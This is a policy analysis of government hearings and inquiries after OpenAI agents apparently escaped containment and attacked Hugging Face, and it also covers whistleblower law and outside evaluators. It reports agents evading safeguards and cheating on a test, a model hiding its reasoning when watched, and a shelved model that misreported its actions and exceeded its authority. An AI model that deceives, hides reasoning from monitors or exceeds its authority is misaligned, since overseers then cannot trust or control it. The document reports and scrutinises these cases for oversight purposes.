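Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the AI hearings of 2023, sent Altman a letter on 9 September with seven questions to answer by 24 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). By then, outside researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice this activity for several weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and had cut off access to the site, so he also asked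 when it found out and why it told nobody.

Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He quoted an OpenAI employee's remark in *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that was true, even a very good report on Hugging Face would leave out much of what Congress needed to know. He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether its board had rejected any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee, both of which could be answered with a clear yes or no.

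Blumenthal then raised GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September. He said the company had disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. He asked why OpenAI had released it only weeks after catching other agents evading its safeguards.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote on the same day. Unlike Casar and Blumenthal, he belonged to the majority, and as chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management he could open a formal investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions, due by 1 October. According to MeriTalk (2026), he also requested many documents, including internal policies, training materials, source code, communications, incident records and the agreements with the outside researchers. A request for the agreements alone would have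 been modest and useful. Asking for source code and training materials as well, with three weeks to comply, gave OpenAI an easy excuse for delay.

Hawley mainly accused OpenAI of continuing the tests after it knew its agents were misbehaving, which he called reckless. OpenAI says some staff saw warning signs but the people in charge did not understand them. Both accounts fit the published facts, and they differ mainly over who knew what and when. METR and Redwood's assessment cannot settle this because it did not examine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Internal messages from late May to early July probably could, so Hawley had good reason to request them.

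He also complained that the outside researchers could not question the internal model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

The next day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His request dealt better than the others with who could check OpenAI's answers, because the agencies already employ people who investigate break-ins, while a senator who receives a thousand transcripts still has to find someone to read them.

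### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September under the title "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He said that he had invited Altman, who declined, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The five witnesses were:

- Chris Painter, the president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research
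- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos

They were well qualified, but none could speak for OpenAI or had taken part in its decisions. Painter described the attack most clearly, explaining that it was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat on the test. METR had published that finding, and the figures he cited, five weeks earlier.

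The week before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The absence of an OpenAI witness therefore mattered more. Hawley's subcommittee is responsible for the census, so its members had an obvious reason to ask what the agents had done on those websites.

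Kokotajlo testified that there had been several rogue "swarms" and that OpenAI had let METR examine only one. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate one death and forbidding questions about the other dinosaurs that got out (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He wanted much more transparency, and he wanted companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. He suggested that reducing the share of computing power used for this from about half to 10% would slow the race considerably.

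Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The previous year, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. He thought training other models to translate it was a brittle solution. The problem matters for any future inquiry because METR and Redwood's assessment depended heavily on reading the agents' reasoning.

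Gaudette told the senators about an attempt to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He warned that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

**Liability.** Hawley wanted AI developers to follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it". He had outlined a bill in the Washington Post the day before. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, the bill would make companies liable for the actions of agents they had designed recklessly, and users liable for agents they had deployed recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.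 Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put Hawley at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

Hawley's slogan was stricter than his bill. A true "you break it, you pay for it" rule would make a company owe damages however careful it had been, but under a recklessness rule the victim must show that the company knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Most of the evidence for that is in the company's files. If OpenAI's account of the warnings in May is right, the company might escape liability because the people in charge did not understand them. Such a rule could reward companies for failing to pass bad news to their leaders.

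Ohm favoured strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He thought existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might already cover some cases, but that the courts would take a long time to work this out. Criminal law is less suitable because it usually requires proof of human intent. For the harms he listed, Ohm's proposal seems better than Hawley's because victims could recover damages without first winning a dispute over internal documents. The case for strict liability is weaker for minor harms, where it might discourage useful products without preventing much.

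Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but warned that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that America would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Gallego doubted that China would refuse to slow down, asking why a government that tightly controls the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His argument is plausible for agents that cause disorder inside China, but less relevant to how fast Chinese companies will improve their models.

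Hawley wasn't proposing a pause. Liability would let American companies carry on as long as they paid for the damage they caused, and a requirement to report incidents would burden them even less. The China argument is much weaker against these measures than against a pause, but the senators tended to discuss all three together. Krishnan reports that several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, and that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

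### After Hawley's deadline

Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the company answered the 16 questions by 1 October, and no reply seems to have been published by early December. The same is true of the requests from Blumenthal and Van Hollen. OpenAI may have replied privately, but that would not have informed the public.

Other authorities moved faster. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the day of the hearing, as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models. A coalition of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, was also seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation into the dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pose to consumers.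 A private group had also sued OpenAI over the incident.

OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information. It had been less cooperative with Casar, and the subpoena probably explains part of the difference. But law enforcement agencies often keep what they collect confidential until they bring a case, so the public may learn less from these inquiries than it would from a congressional report.

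### Who brought the facts out

OpenAI defended itself against its critics in Congress by saying it had already done what they wanted. Its spokesman Nate Evans said in September, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". This defence is fair for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed facts that embarrassed it, let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and gave them more data when they asked. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent.

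The timing also favors OpenAI, which had promised its report and brought in METR and Redwood before Casar sent his letters, so Congress can't take credit for either step.

| What became public | When | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Unauthorised actions by both companies' models in British tests | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
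| The agents' message board | Early August | OpenAI, at a security conference |
| Anthropic's experiments on what its models believed | 24 August | Anthropic, in its reply to Casar |
| The number of agents involved | 26 August | METR and Redwood |
| The warning signs that staff saw in May | 26 August | OpenAI |
| The posts on the German website | By 9 September | Outside researchers |
| Activity on federal government websites | Late September | OpenAI |

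Only the experiments clearly came from a congressional question. Casar's letter may also have influenced OpenAI's report, which the company published 16 days after learning what 29 members of Congress wanted to know. But OpenAI was also answering Hugging Face, journalists, state prosecutors and other AI companies, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each of them influenced the report.

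OpenAI's defence is much weaker on how many other incidents there were. On 10 August, Casar asked whether the company believed it had identified every unauthorised action by these models. By the end of September, outsiders had found the German website, OpenAI had reported the activity on government sites, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating numerous other cases, according to Reuters. A detailed report on one attack could not have answered Casar's question, and neither company has given him the count of internal incidents he requested. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, but Blumenthal, who is expected to gain subpoena power, has already asked OpenAI for the full list.

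## What did the companies say when New York and the House of Commons questioned them?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified together at two public hearings on the 2026 incidents, before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 and before a House of Commons committee in London on 13 October. Google's witness in London came from Google DeepMind. Congress has never held a public hearing on the incidents with the leading developers together. Neither the council nor the committee regulates the companies, but both got answers that people can compare.

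### Sworn answers in New York

The Speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, argued that the city had to act because the federal government was letting AI companies regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Three of the four companies agreed to come only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas. The fourth, SpaceXAI, is one of the companies with an F in the AI Safety Index, and it answered no questions. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI received a subpoena and replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. The city then turned to legal action.

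Menin asked the others to commit, under oath, to withholding any model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. The question was well designed because it specified what would count as a failure and what the company would then have to do, and it didn't let the company pick its outside evaluators. The answers below come from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

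| Company and witness | Can you quantify catastrophic risk? | Will you withhold a model that fails an outside test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Morgan Dwyer | No answer reported | OpenAI won't release models it considers unsafe, and would delay launches again if necessary |
| Anthropic, Logan Graham | Anthropic has worked on this for four years and publishes how likely it thinks some threats are | Independent evaluation is among the most important parts of the process, but no commitment reported |
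| Google, Alice Friend | Science offers no rigorous basis for precise probabilities of some catastrophic risks | Google uses frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities, but no commitment reported |
| Meta, Shane Cahill | He did not want to be imprecise | Meta has several layers of safety measures, but no commitment reported |

Dwyer seemed to say yes, but did not say what OpenAI would do if someone else considered a model unsafe, which is what Menin had asked. Dwyer pointed out that outside organisations and the American and British governments contribute to OpenAI's evaluations, but they can do that without having any say in the decision. This matters when they disagree with OpenAI, as the UK AI Security Institute seemed to over GPT-6 Astra.

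A company would have good reasons to refuse the promise as Menin worded it. A badly designed test could block a safe model, and almost any model will fail some test. But a company could have offered a narrower promise, such as accepting a qualified evaluator's verdict if both sides had agreed on the test and the pass mark beforehand. The Council could then have written that promise into a bill.

Reports of the hearing gave much less attention to liability. One of the ten bills the Council was considering would let people sue AI companies, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. Mark Zuckerberg had argued three weeks before the hearing that labs already face "significant liability", so someone could have asked Cahill which harms Meta accepts it would have to pay for.

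### Is "we cannot give a number" an evasion?

A company representative who declines under oath to give any figure for the risk from AI looks evasive when some of the industry's best-known people have given one. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade".

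There is a better reason for the suspicion than inconsistency, though. Whoever approves a release has decided that the risk is low enough. It is hard to see how a company could decide that responsibly if it can't tell whether a model has a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Friend also objected only to *precise* probabilities, so Menin could have accepted a range or asked whether Google thought the chance was above 1%.

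But Friend may have been describing the science correctly. Amodei's and Hubinger's figures are personal judgements about what the whole industry might cause, and neither measures how dangerous a particular Google model is. Nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no models to sell, hedged similarly when it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November. In the part of the letter Burnham read out, which gave no probability, the institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

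A calculation with invented numbers shows why both sides have a point. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, 5% of them get past its safeguards, and 1% of those carry out an attack they could not have managed alone. That would mean one attack every 20 years. Testers can estimate the 5% reasonably well by attacking the safeguards themselves, but the 1% is close to a guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the result ranges from one attack every 200 years to one every two years.

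Publishing "one every 20 years" without the range would mislead people. Seeing the whole calculation would help them, because it shows which figure needs more research and that halving the safeguards' failure rate halves the risk, whatever the third figure is. Loss of control is harder to estimate this way, because researchers don't agree on the steps that would lead to it.

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated the odds of serious accidents, and critics objected that it greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Although the figure was poor, the work behind it was very useful. It had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major dangers, and both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident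 in March 1979.

By that standard, Graham gave the best of the reported answers, because he referred to published estimates that a critic can examine. The obvious next step was to ask him to state the figures for the record and explain how Anthropic reached them. Friend's answer was accurate but incomplete. Cahill's was the weakest, since he could have avoided false precision by giving a range.

No authority in New York or London had decided how much catastrophic risk a company may impose on the public, so there was no official limit to compare even a good estimate with. A company that announced a 0.1% risk could expect outrage from some people and relief from others, but no official would have been obliged to act.

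### The London split over mandatory rules

On 22 September the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs, sent each company ten questions. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on reporting by Wired, the questions covered compulsory safety tests, the AI Security Institute's access to models and training data, and whether executives who approve a release should be personally liable. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee also asked for written answers before the hearing.

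At the hearing, MPs asked whether AI safety needed binding law. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some elements to be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting, and thought relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a bad long-term plan. When asked directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta said Britain already had regulators for particular sectors, so it was not starting from scratch.

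Neither Larter nor Sherman opposed new laws. Sherman's position was consistent, since he had called Britain's strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" in February, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. But a standard binds companies only if they have a duty to follow it, and Larter was asked about that duty.

Google's answer in London can be compared with its answer in New York, where Friend had supported a comprehensive federal framework (dpa-AFX, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Google mainly wants a single set of American rules. Supporting a federal law was also an indirect argument against the ten local bills that New York councillors were considering. A comparison of the companies should therefore include which government's rules each one supports, and when.

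OpenAI's support was not new either, as it had called in September for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development. Google and Meta can afford compliance at least as well as Anthropic and OpenAI can, so the split can't be explained by the common complaint that such rules favour rich companies, repeated in TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*.

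Companies can easily support "mandatory rules" before anyone has drafted them, and Sam Altman's enthusiasm for licensing faded within two years. Duff Gordon's support for compulsory incident reporting is more useful than a general endorsement, because MPs can put it in a bill and see whether OpenAI still supports it.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired that the session was meant to expose the companies' disagreements and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He had evidently made up his mind, which may have influenced his description of "disarray among the tech giants". But the most damaging evidence that day came from government officials, who had no reason to help his case.

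### A testing institute that cannot stop a release

Henry de Zoete, the director of the UK AI Security Institute, told the committee that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. If the institute thought a model was dangerous, it could not stop the company from releasing it. MPs asked Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, which oversees the institute, whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she said that it was for the moment.

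Other regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. This is partly the government's choice. In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. A medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. This approach makes sense for most products, but a model could escape during training, before it reaches a point of use.

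Because access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it for the next version of a model. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 in September. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review future frontier models. A month later Booth-Smith, who works for Anthropic, told MPs that voluntary commitments were not enough.

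Giving the institute access to a model doesn't ensure that the weaknesses it finds are fixed before release. During the same Lords exchange, a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". This may be less serious than it sounds, because skilled testers usually find some way past a model's safeguards, and a company might fix the worst weaknesses or rely on other protections. But under the voluntary regime, Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining weaknesses were acceptable.

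The best argument for keeping cooperation with the institute voluntary is that companies may be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. They also lend it models and expertise that a regulator might struggle to obtain. The committee accepted that voluntary cooperation had enabled the institute's work, but still wanted someone else to have the power to act when the institute and a company disagree.

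Parliament has had trouble getting answers from the institute. Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

### *Guardrails for growth*

On 18 November, five weeks after the hearing, the committee published its conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protections:

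1. No definition of unacceptable harms or levels of risk
2. No legal power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of safety claims
4. Weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment
5. No required evidence of safety before release
6. No compulsory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
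9. Inadequate liability and compensation
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The eighth gap concerns models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so any safety check has to happen before release.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Developers would have to repeat their assessments when a system's abilities, safeguards or uses changed significantly.

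This division of labour deals well with the dispute about numbers. Scientists would estimate the risk, however uncertainly, and elected politicians would decide how much of it to accept. At present each company does both, and the committee heard that the companies' thresholds differ.

The proposal would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to halt a training run in Texas. It would have more influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The committee also wants an international convention, but insists that seeking one should not delay protection in Britain.

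By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response is due in January 2027, and none had appeared by early December. The closest so far came on 30 November, when Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of other committees' chairs, that AI was at a "tipping point". He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on companies, and public benefit. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

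Burnham's plan and the MPs' report both cover incident reporting and independent checks. But the plan doesn't include a power to block a release, the weakness de Zoete had described most plainly. The government had recently rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models in an emergency, so it may resist the regulator's strongest powers. An agreement in late 2027 would come a year after the committee's warning, and national laws would still have to follow.

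### Which format worked better?

| | New York | London |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in advance | Companies sent letters setting out their positions | Ten written questions, three weeks before |
| Company witnesses | Senior representatives of four companies | Mostly policy executives from the same four |
| Oath | Yes | None reported |
| Other witnesses | Former employees | Former employees, then government officials |
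| Follow-up | Ten bills, and legal action against SpaceXAI | An inquiry that stays open |
| Published findings | None apparent by early December | A report after five weeks |

The House of Commons committee was better prepared than New York. It sent the companies ten questions three weeks before the hearing, so they could hardly claim that they needed to check, and MPs could spend the hearing on whatever the written answers left out. The order of witnesses also helped. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs heard from former employees first, put their evidence directly to the companies, and then questioned officials.

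Witnesses in New York testified under oath, which makes a false statement of fact riskier. The oath adds little when witnesses answer with opinions and intentions, as most of them did. Nobody could prosecute Dwyer for perjury if OpenAI later released a model that outsiders considered unsafe, because she had promised only to rely on OpenAI's own view. Commons committees can also take evidence under oath but rarely do.

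New York can ask a court to enforce its subpoena, and the case against SpaceXAI will test how effective that power is. A Commons committee can summon people in Britain but has little means of punishing them if they refuse, and in practice it cannot compel executives abroad to attend. Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018 and suffered no formal penalty.

No chief executive appeared in either city, and the lack of technical witnesses in London left it unclear why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon told MPs the company shelved the model because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. In September, however, OpenAI had said that the model sometimes misreported its actions and exceeded its authority. A model could have all these faults, but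 refusing too little is a different problem from misreporting its work. An engineer who had run the tests could have explained which fault led OpenAI to shelve the model and how badly it had failed.

The House of Commons committee's greatest advantage is its follow-up after the questioning. The committee cites its evidence by question number, so readers can check its conclusions against what witnesses said. It also plans to track companies' commitments and return to unanswered questions. It could start by asking OpenAI which incident-reporting rule it would accept, and asking Google DeepMind for a yes-or-no answer.

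## What do employees and outside evaluators add to what companies say?

In October 2026 the New York City Council and a House of Commons committee both heard from former employees, who could describe things that company representatives had no reason to mention. Employees know which documents exist and which promises a company has quietly dropped. Outside evaluators know less about how a company works day to day, but they can test its claims and compare them with its data. Both groups depend on the company they describe, employees for salary and shares and evaluators for access.

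### Contracts and shares

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which someone promises not to criticise a company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. Companies often ask departing staff to sign one in return for severance pay.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement was unusually harsh. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to disclose that they had promised. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified at Hawley's Senate hearing two years later, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

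Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed because he hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them, so this doesn't prove that he lied. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said they would keep their equity. Even though OpenAI said it had never taken back equity, the threat of losing it may have kept people quiet, and nobody knows how many.

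Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Equity discourages employees from criticizing their company even when no contract forbids it, because damaging its reputation may also damage their own savings. A private company also usually controls when former staff can sell their shares, so it can punish a critic by excluding them from a sale. Anthropic's stock market listing weakens that control, since former employees will eventually be able to sell to anyone. According to SCL, former employees who testified in London described similar pressures, including contractual restrictions and financial disincentives.

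### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked frontier developers to accept four principles, which in condensed form are:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
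2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and rivals and attackers could read whatever the employee published. The signatories tried to address this objection by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed. A company can therefore make public disclosures less likely by building a channel that employees trust.

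OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. A company hotline covers only part of the second principle, because the company still receives the complaint and decides how to respond.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reported two days later that the post had over 150 million views.

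Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher company valuation. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which his warning could have made less valuable. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right.

His statements also need different kinds of evidence.

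| Coxon's statement | Kind of claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models know when someone is testing them and think about it | Observation | Records of the models' reasoning during tests |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of other people's beliefs | Colleagues' statements, or an anonymous staff survey |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Records of particular decisions |
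| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Forecast | Trends in test results, and eventually events |

Two of Coxon's colleagues quickly supported his claim about beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave the figure of more than 10% that later came up in Britain. But Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, while Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, little more than three years away. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

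More usefully, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marks added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A legislator can ask Anthropic whether these descriptions are accurate, and what it would do if they stayed true, without accepting anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

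Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. His prediction is reasonable, and the racing models partly support it, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic than William Saunders's testimony about specific security flaws was against OpenAI.

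Forlini complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon had asked other researchers to consider demanding different conditions, but he offered the public very little. The criticism is fair if he is a campaigner, but it matters less if he is a witness, since witnesses don't need to have a policy.

Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that same week, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. These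 statements did not address the charge that Anthropic was itself in the race, although Amodei did agree that the race was too fast.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken a rule. This is a problem for AI because it has few rules, and those are new. The "Right to Warn" signatories wrote that ordinary protections were not enough because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

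Because Anthropic is now a listed company, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 forbids it to punish American employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. This would help an engineer who thought that Anthropic had lied to investors about a model's safety. But Anthropic has openly told investors that it is pursuing AI that builds better AI, so an employee who considers that plan reckless has no fraud to report.

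California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against an employee for reporting activities that the employee has reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

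The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not have covered someone like Coxon, who worked on how to train models. It also protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not statements to a newspaper or on social media.

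In California, an employee responsible for safety has a good claim to whistleblower protection if they report that engineers have disconnected the monitoring on a model that can write working cyberattacks. Protection is less certain for an employee who warns that the company is improving its models too fast for anyone to keep control of them. That warning may be more important, but it describes the company's public strategy, and a court could easily find the danger too general.

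Protecting every such warning could turn any disagreement about strategy into a protected disclosure. A sensible compromise would be to protect general warnings when employees take them to the board or a regulator, and to protect publication only when the danger is specific or the private channels have failed.

Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report breaches of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", or security lapses like those Saunders described, which could let someone steal advanced AI. Employees could not sign these rights away, and one who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay.

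Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. British law already protects people who report dangers to health and safety, whether or not the dangers are illegal. But it sets stricter conditions for going to the press, and Britain has no AI regulator to receive such reports.

### Five kinds of access

An outside evaluator can check only what its access allows.

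| Access | What evaluators can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model behaves and how easily its safeguards fail | Internal models, and what a model can do without safeguards |
| Early model | Dangerous capabilities before release | How the company trained the model, and any changes after the test |
| Internal data | Trends across unreleased models, and how often monitors raise alarms | Records that the company did not offer |
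| Staff interviews | Why managers made a decision, and which figures the staff distrust | What employees don't know or are afraid to say |
| A permanent place inside | How the company behaves over months, including when something goes wrong | Whatever remains off limits |

Public models and early access remain useful even when evaluators can see internal data and documents. Anyone can repeat a test on a public model, but only a few people can repeat one that used internal data. Evaluators with early access to a model can also run experiments that documents cannot replace. For example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It has also attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI to see what those systems would miss.

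On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

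Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A worried employee could therefore talk to the researchers instead of resigning or posting on X. But California's law does not list outside evaluators among those who may receive a protected report, so the employee would have to trust Anthropic not to object.

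### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already finished most of a separate investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If it was, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, leaving less time for tests and safeguards.

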